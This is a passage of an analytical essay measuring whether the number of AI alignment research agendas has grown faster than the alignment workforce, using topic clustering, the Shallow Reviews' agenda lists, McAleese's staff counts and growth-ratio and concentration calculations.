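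Matt Brooks divided the same EA Forum posts into 2, 5, 12, 30 and 60 clusters to see what each level showed. None of the five numbers is the true number of topics.

Some methods choose the number automatically, but the analyst still has to set limits. *Agentic AutoSurvey* (2025), which describes software for writing literature reviews, picks the number with the best silhouette score. For each paper, the score is

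$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

where $a$ is its average distance from papers in its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the clusters are well separated. But the software tries only values from 5 to 15, so it would never find 40 topics, however varied the papers were.

BERTopic, a widely used text-clustering program, needs a minimum size for each topic but not a preset number of topics. The default minimum is ten documents, according to *Disaster Informatics after the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2025). *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) raised it to 100 and found 70 topics in research on language processing. A lower minimum would probably have produced more.

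A fixed minimum number of papers per topic is especially misleading in a growing field. With a minimum of ten and each year clustered separately, Silva's 34 safety papers for 2020 could form at most three topics, while the 1,282 for 2025 could form up to 128. A small line of research might appear as a new topic in 2025 only because it had reached ten papers.

### Attempts on newer data

Nobody seems to have repeated Kirchner and colleagues' analysis on newer papers with the same rules. The nearest attempts used other methods and collections:

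- *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) mapped which terms occur together in peer-reviewed safety papers and found four clusters. The largest concerns people and society, including trust and accountability, and another reflects growing attention to cybersecurity.
- *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) sorted abstracts from a collection of 497 alignment papers into topics, but the program takes the number of topics as an input.
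- *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) used BERTopic and a map of related terms on AI safety and AI ethics papers. Its authors used the results to help design their taxonomies, but thought they were too coarse for detailed analysis.

The four clusters of 2025 cover different subjects from the five of 2022, because peer-reviewed papers contain much less of the theory that people post on the Alignment Forum. The two counts are close mainly because both are small.

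CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* looked for safety research in a map that groups papers by citations instead of wording. CSET chose the three areas in advance (robustness, interpretability and reward learning) and said they weren't a complete list, so its work can't show how many areas there are.

The 2025 Shallow Review's editors were dissatisfied with both their automated clustering and an AI system's attempt to revise their taxonomy to fit the papers.

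### Making the counts comparable

Comparing a count for 2022 with one for 2026 would require the same language model, clustering method and settings. Keeping the number of clusters, $k$, at five would guarantee the same answer in both years, so the rule for choosing $k$ has to stay the same instead. Each year should also contribute the same number of papers, so that growth in publishing alone doesn't add topics.

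The rule for collecting papers matters just as much. *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020* describes a database that began with about 350 papers and added others that cited at least three of them, if an AI model was confident they were about safety. It now has close to 4,000 papers. Anyone could apply the same rule again, but the database's creator acknowledges that it favours work connected to the starting papers and underrepresents blog posts. If a series of counts added the Alignment Forum halfway through, a new cluster for theory would probably appear, even though that research already existed.

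One could also train a topic model once and apply it to later papers, as *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* does to keep its labels consistent. But a frozen model can't add new topics, so one trained in 2022 would have to put papers on emergent misalignment in the nearest old topic or leave them out. A better way to count agendas would be to pool the papers from all years, cluster them once, and count how many clusters contain work from each year.

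The analyst should then test whether the clusters are stable by repeating the analysis with different random starting points, slightly different settings and some papers removed, and checking whether the same papers stay together. *Whose fairness?* (2026) did part of this for 692 papers on bias in AI. It found four clusters and compared them with five domains assigned by hand. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a chance match, was 0.53. The paper also reports a rerun with default settings, to check that the agreement didn't come from tuning. The two methods matched fairly well but gave different totals, partly because most papers in the language model domain fell into two clusters.

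*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* found that the wording of safety papers was becoming more like that of ethics papers, but noted that AI writing tools may be making scientific prose more uniform. Text clusters could therefore move closer together without any change in the research.

Fixed headings avoid most of these problems. The number of topics can't grow under them, but they can still show how papers are distributed. In Silva's data, interpretability and related work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. People didn't abandon the topic, since the number of such papers rose from 19 to about 417. The 2020 share is also doubtful, because in another classification, of papers at three large machine learning conferences, adversarial robustness was the largest topic in 2020–2022. Both classifications had only a few dozen papers for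 2020, and Silva warns that shares based on so few are unstable.

### Comparison with the hand-made lists

The topic lists and the landscape reviews agree on several main divisions. Open Philanthropy, the CHAI postdoc, O'Brien and colleagues and the Shallow Reviews all separate work on understanding a model's internals from adversarial testing, and all include theory. Kirchner and colleagues also found a theory cluster, which they described as relatively isolated from the rest. Their agreement is the most convincing because they derived their clusters from the texts. Those who compiled lists by hand had read many of the same overviews, so they could be expected to use similar headings.

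The older clusters and the newer lists differ on agents and tools. In 2022 it made sense to group language models with other systems that don't act for themselves. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was asking for research on language models that plan and carry out tasks, and O'Brien and colleagues had a sub-area for monitoring them, so language models now fall on both sides of the 2022 division. The Shallow Reviews leave out most of what Kirchner and colleagues grouped under governance.

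The lists also differ on which ideas count as active. The 2023 landscape review had already put iterated amplification in its Graveyard, but O'Brien and colleagues gave it a separate sub-area. Nine experts rated it, more than rated most of the top 15 sub-areas, and their scores averaged 4.00 out of 5 for importance and 3.22 for tractability. These ratings show that experts still thought the problem worth solving, but they don't measure how many people were working on it.

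## Whether agendas have grown with the workforce

Stephen McAleese counted technical staff in September 2022 and September 2025, while the three Shallow Reviews listed agendas in late 2023, 2024 and 2025. Only 2025 has both counts, so the comparison requires estimates of the workforce in 2023 and 2024. If the workforce grew at a steady 30% a year between McAleese's two counts, it had about 359 people in 2023 and 466 in 2024. The closest thing to a list of agendas for 2022 is Thomas Larsen's overview, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, which has 24 rows.

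| Year | Researchers (FTEs) | Range | Agendas | Range | Researchers per agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 277, staff list | 200–370 | 24, rows in Larsen's overview | 5–24 | 11.5 |
| 2023 | 359, interpolated | 359–522 | 57, lowest-level entries | 5–57 | 6.3 |
| 2024 | 466, interpolated | 466–605 | 68, lowest-level entries | 6–68 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | 604, staff list | 604–920 | about 70, the editors' own count | 21–105 | 8.6 |

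The range for researchers in 2022 is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if errors in different rows were independent. The upper figures for 2023 and 2024 come from applying McAleese's newer backcast to his 2025 table, and the figure of 920 includes an allowance for organisations he may have missed. For agendas, the low figures are Kirchner's five text clusters in 2022, the top headings of the Shallow Reviews in 2023 and 2024, and Open Philanthropy's 21 research areas in 2025. The figure of 105 is the number of sub-areas in O'Brien and colleagues' survey.

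The last column divides the total from one list by the total from another, but the lists don't cover the same people. For example, the Shallow Reviews have an entry for the ordinary training of chatbots, but McAleese leaves out most of the people who do that work.

### The growth ratio

Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the numbers of agendas at two dates, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ the numbers of researchers. The growth ratio is

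$$r = \frac{A_2/A_1 - 1}{N_2/N_1 - 1}.$$

When the ratio $r$ is 1, the number of agendas grows as fast as the workforce, and the average number of people per agenda stays the same. Above 1, the number of agendas grows faster than the workforce, and the average falls. Below 1, the average rises. A negative ratio means that the number of agendas fell while the workforce grew.

Whether agendas grew faster than the workforce depends on the starting year. From 2022, agendas grew by 192% and researchers by 118%, so $r$ is 1.6. From 2023, agendas grew by 23% and researchers by 68%, so $r$ is 0.33.

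The 2022 starting point is the worse of the two. Most entries in Larsen's list are organisations, and he and his co-author say they included only a few academics because they didn't know most of the academic work well. Gavin Leech's list a year later included agendas that only one person was pursuing. The rise from 24 to 57 in about a year therefore reflects different ideas of what to list. The ratio from 2022 to 2025 also depends on which 2022 headcount is used. It is 0.95 with 200 researchers instead of 277, and 3.0 with 370.

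The comparison from 2023 at least uses a single series of reviews. The next table repeats it with different growth rates for both agendas and researchers. The low, middle and high rates for researchers come from different guesses about the organisations McAleese's first list left out.

| Agendas, 2023 to 2025 | Change | Researchers +46% (21% a year) | Researchers +68% (30% a year) | Researchers +110% (45% a year) |
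|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 to 53, with the 2025 black-box entries regrouped as in 2024 | −7% | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| 57 to 70, as counted | +23% | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 51 to 70, leaving out laboratories in 2023 | +37% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 57 to 105, switching to O'Brien and colleagues' list | +84% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.76 |

The regrouped count replaces the 25 black-box entries of 2025 with the roughly eight that covered the same topics a year earlier. This overcorrects, because a few of the 25, such as emergent misalignment, were new. The row that starts from 51 is fairer if the editors' count of 70 excludes their company profiles.

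Every ratio is below 1 when both agenda counts come from the Shallow Reviews. The 2025 edition would need 96 entries for the ratio to reach 1 at the middle growth rate. The ratio rises above 1 only with a switch to a different, finer list, and that comparison has the same fault as the one with Larsen's overview.

However, two other calculations reverse the direction. McAleese's newer backcast estimates 522 researchers in 2023, so the workforce grows by only 16% to 2025 and $r$ is about 1.5. This result is easy to reject because the backcast ignores hiring at existing organisations. The second calculation, which is harder to reject, counts only the list's entries under a topic. These went from 51 in 2023 to 47 in 2024, and then to about 70 in 2025 if all of those are topics. The ratio is −0.26 for the first year and 1.6 for the second, but the editors moved many groups into "Miscellaneous"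 in 2024 and dropped that heading in 2025, so neither ratio is strong evidence about research. Over both years, the ratio is 0.55.

The figure is therefore more likely to be below 1 than above it, but this result depends on 13 extra entries. The editors can add or remove more entries than that by reorganising a heading.

### Workforce estimates inside the reviews

The Shallow Reviews also estimate the FTEs behind most entries, which allows a comparison without McAleese's lists. Leech suggested in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* that these estimates and the funding amounts might be a reasonable proxy for the size of each effort. No edition gives a total, so the totals below are sums of the FTE estimates for each entry. They leave out the entry for ordinary chatbot training and take figures such as "100+" at their minimum.

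| Edition | Entries | Without an estimate | Sum of the rest (FTEs) | Ordinary chatbot training (FTEs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, whole list | 57 | 17 | about 500 | about 1,000 |
| 2024, whole list | 68 | 14 | 550–1,350 | 1,000+ |
| 2025, black-box and white-box branches | 39 | 3 | 700–1,850 | over 500, shared by six entries |

These sums aren't totals for the field. Almost a third of the 2023 entries have no number, including reward learning, red-teaming and two scalable-oversight projects at large companies. The 2023 sum also counts EleutherAI's 12 FTEs but not the roughly 50 part-time volunteers mentioned in a note. Some other numbers cover a wider group than the heading suggests. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gives 80 people for OpenAI's safety systems team, but adds that many of them work on preventing bad language and copyright violations.

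Double counting is a bigger problem. In 2023 Leech listed the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague twice, with four FTEs for research on how language models interact and four for a theory of agents made of smaller agents. Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak appear under both, and McAleese puts the whole group at five people in 2025. The two entries for activation engineering, with about 15 and 20 FTEs, also share several names.

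There is more double counting in 2025, because the editors divided the work more finely. Arb Research gives the same ten names and the same estimate, 30–60 FTEs, for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, appears under five of the 14 white-box entries. Those 14 entries total 384–934 FTEs, at least three times the 122 people at organisations that McAleese classes as interpretability. His figure is lower partly because he puts all of Google DeepMind under a miscellaneous heading and misses many academics, but double counting must account for much of the gap.

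Following the same agenda from one edition to the next is safer than adding up different ones.

| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability, including sparse autoencoders | 80 | 110+ | 150–300 |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 6 | 10–50 | 10–100 |
| Developmental interpretability (how structure forms during training) | 10 | 10+ | 10–50 |
| AI control (getting safe work out of models that may be untrustworthy) | 10 | 9 | 5–50 |
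| Supervising AI systems that improve other AI systems | 2 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Brain-like AGI | 1 | 1 | 1–5 |

Mechanistic interpretability, already the largest of these agendas, gained between 70 and 220 people in two years. The whole workforce grew by about 245 in the same period, according to the interpolated staff count. Interpretability plausibly accounted for a large share of that growth, but the editors and McAleese define the field differently, so the figures don't establish that the share was as high as 90%. The two smallest agendas barely changed in size.

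The bands give little information about the agendas in between. The lower bound for control in 2025 is below the 2024 estimate, although the 2025 entry names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute as well as Redwood Research. The editors had switched from an estimate for one organisation to a wide guess for several, so they were surely not suggesting that control had shrunk.

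The bands are also too wide to show whether people became more or less evenly spread across agendas. In 2023, the effective number of agendas was 9.5 for the 33 topic entries with a number, again excluding chatbot training. In 2024, it was about 6 if every agenda was at the bottom of its band, 14 at the midpoints and 17 at the top. Including chatbot training lowers the 2023 figure to 1.8, because that entry has about three quarters of the people.

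### People per organisation

Larsen's overview gives a size for 22 of its 24 rows. The sizes range from about one person, who spent a summer on externalised reasoning oversight, to about 35 technical staff at Anthropic. If only the causal group is counted for the Future of Humanity Institute, the rows add up to between 227 and 248 people, an average of ten to eleven per row. The typical row has about nine. Five organisations (Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, CHAI and Conjecture) account for just over half of the people.

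The total is higher than the 197 people McAleese found at named organisations in the same year. Part of the gap comes from Anthropic, where the two estimates differ by 20 people. Both estimates were rough, and Larsen put a question mark after his.

If each organisation is counted as one agenda, McAleese's lists suggest that agendas grew more slowly than the number of researchers between 2022 and 2025. The raw lists show almost equal growth, with an average of 9.4 people per named organisation in 2022 and 9.2 in 2025, but the 2022 list omits 20 organisations that already existed and appear on the 2025 list. Adding them gives 41 organisations in 2022, with 340 people if the 20 were already at their present size, or about 270 if they were half that size. From that baseline, the number of organisations grew by 61% and the number of people by 78% to 125%, so the growth rate for organisations was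 0.5 to 0.8 times the rate for people.

One organisation can pursue several agendas. Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, working on subjects from interpretability and control to the model's character and welfare. The organisation counts mainly show that the typical safety group is still small, even though the field has grown.

### How evenly people are spread

McAleese's 2025 table puts each organisation in one of 17 categories, which is enough to calculate how concentrated the workforce is. The largest category is "Misc technical AI safety research" with 190 FTEs, followed by interpretability (122), evaluations (100) and safety of large language models (82). The other 13 categories have 110 people between them. Weighting each category by its share of the 604 gives an effective number of

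$$\frac{1}{0.315^2 + 0.202^2 + 0.166^2 + 0.136^2 + \dots} \approx 5.3.$$

The workforce is therefore about as concentrated as it would be in five equal categories.

The miscellaneous category, which has 31% of the people, distorts this figure because it isn't a line of research. It contains Google DeepMind, Apart Research, MATS, the Stanford Center for AI Safety and 11 others. The effective number stays at about 5.1 if these 15 organisations do much the same mixture of work as everyone else, and rises to 9.9 if each is counted as a separate category. The true number is probably in between, since several of them do interpretability or evaluations.

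McAleese gives each organisation a single label, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability, whatever their team. Moving Anthropic to the miscellaneous category reduces the effective number to 4.7. A category can also contain many agendas. Interpretability includes both Goodfire, a company with 29 people on the list, and Simplex, two researchers with an unusual theory of what a model must keep track of to make predictions.

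The table also includes founding dates, so the calculation can be repeated for 2022 by assuming that every organisation had its present size and subject from the start. On that assumption, there were 386 people in 12 categories in 2022, with an effective number of 3.6. By 2025, the number of people had grown by 56% and the effective number by 46%, a ratio of 0.8. Without the miscellaneous category, the number of people doubled while the effective number rose only from 4.7 to 5.1, a ratio of 0.1.

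Much of this rise comes from evaluations, where the count goes from zero in 2022 to 100 people in 2025. The zero is wrong, because Larsen describes Beth Barnes building tests of whether language models could seek power at the Alignment Research Center in 2022, before METR became a separate organisation. Redwood Research is listed under "AI control" for every year, although in 2022 it was working on interpretability and adversarial training. The backcast therefore gives a very rough trend, but one person assigned all the categories at one time, so the headings did not change between the two dates.

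### Concentration, splitting or a better search

A ratio below 1 could be the result of most newcomers joining a few large agendas. If so, the large agendas should take most of the growth, and new ones should stay small. The staff list supports this fairly well. Of the 243 people at organisations that the table dates to 2023 or later (including the Prague group, which is older), 165 (68%) work in evaluations or interpretability. Five of the 17 categories have no organisation from before 2023. One is evaluations, and the other four have ten people in total.

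This also fits how people enter the field. Interpretability has plenty of projects ready for beginners, as Leech noted in 2023 when he called it an excellent way in. A theoretical agenda that only one person understands can't easily take on ten more people. But hardly any organisations were dedicated to evaluations in 2022, so the large agendas that newcomers join aren't always old.

Another possibility is that agendas multiply because large ones split. If so, there should be more entries under the old headings, each with fewer people. There are more entries. Iterative alignment went from one to six, and ambitious mechanistic interpretability became several approaches with different goals. But the entries don't appear smaller. In 2023, those for understanding and controlling models, excluding evaluations, averaged 15 FTEs. In 2025, the comparable black-box and white-box entries had between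 23 and 62 each. Double counting could hide a decrease, since a researcher who works on two halves of a former agenda may be counted in both. Splitting may therefore have made the average agenda smaller, but the reviews don't show that it did.

A more sceptical reading is that the lists merely got more thorough. If that is the whole explanation, many "new" entries should be old research, and the count should rise most when the editors search harder. The increase from 2023 to 2024 fits this pattern well. The editors began scraping conference papers and looking for academics, and at most nine of the entries they added could be new research. The next year is less clear, because the editors spent twice as long on each entry and ended up with far more links, yet the total rose only from 68 to about 70. However, a harder search doesn't always produce a longer list, since the editors can file what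 they find under existing entries.

Later reviews search more thoroughly and divide research more finely, and both changes inflate the growth in agendas. Correcting for them would lower the ratio, which strengthens the case that researchers have multiplied faster than agendas. Research that never reaches the reviews, such as exploratory work without a manifesto or unpublished projects inside companies, is the main thing that could weaken that case. If newcomers disproportionately start agendas of this kind, the reviews would understate the growth in agendas.

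On balance, the evidence suggests that people moved into a few large areas, and that most of the extra entries came from searching more closely and dividing agendas more finely. Some new agendas appeared, but the data are not good enough to count them reliably.

### Other sciences

Research on science as a whole gives some idea of what to expect. Milojević (2015) measured how much intellectual territory a literature covers by counting the different phrases in its article titles. A larger literature would contain more phrases simply because of its size, so she compares equal samples. In her slides on the method, each sample is 10,000 title words, or about 1,000 articles. If a sample of the same size contains more distinct phrases than before, the field has become more varied.

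Using this measure, Milojević found that the territory of science grew only linearly from 1900 to 2020, while the number of publications grew roughly exponentially. Publications doubled every nine years from the end of the Second World War to the mid-1970s and every 15 years since. She also found that a field's territory and its number of publications didn't necessarily grow in the same periods.

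Physics World reports a similar result from an index of knowledge called KQI. The index's developers found that it grew linearly in every discipline, at different rates, while publications grew exponentially. They argue that each addition to knowledge now takes more papers. That conclusion depends on the index measuring knowledge, which is a much stronger assumption than counting phrases requires.

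If alignment followed the same pattern, its growth ratio would fall over time. If the list of agendas kept gaining 6.5 entries a year, its average from 2023 to 2025, and the workforce kept growing by 30% a year, the growth ratio would be 0.33 after two years and 0.09 after ten, when there would be 122 agendas and about 4,800 researchers. This projection is an illustration rather than a forecast. It shows that the average number of researchers per agenda keeps rising when agendas are added at a constant rate and the workforce grows by a constant percentage.

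Milojević's equal samples measure variety, though, so they are closer to the effective number than to the number of entries in a list of agendas. A rare topic may be absent from a sample of 1,000 articles and still have its own heading in a review, so the total number of topics in science could have grown faster than linearly.

She also found that articles by large teams cover a narrower range of ideas than the same number of articles by small teams. If this holds in alignment, adding people to a few large company teams would widen the field less than funding many small groups. The finding is a correlation, however, and large teams may choose different kinds of problems.

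Citations also tend to concentrate on fewer papers as fields grow. According to ZME Science's *There are more studies than ever but innovation is lagging*, when electrical engineering produced about 10,000 studies a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received around 9% of citations and the bottom half received 44%. Once the field passed 100,000 studies a year, the top 1% received almost 17% and the bottom half 20%. This is at most a loose parallel to newcomers choosing the largest alignment agendas, because the figures count citations rather than people and alignment is a tiny field by comparison.

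These comparisons make a ratio below 1 unsurprising, but they cover a century of science, whereas the alignment series covers two years. The alignment workforce only about doubled in the three years between McAleese's two counts, though scientific output as a whole needs 15 years to double at the recent rate. Milojević's method could in principle be applied to alignment papers, which would avoid arguments about where one agenda ends. But the early literature is too small, because each sample needs about 1,000 articles and Silva's conference data reach that number only in 2025.
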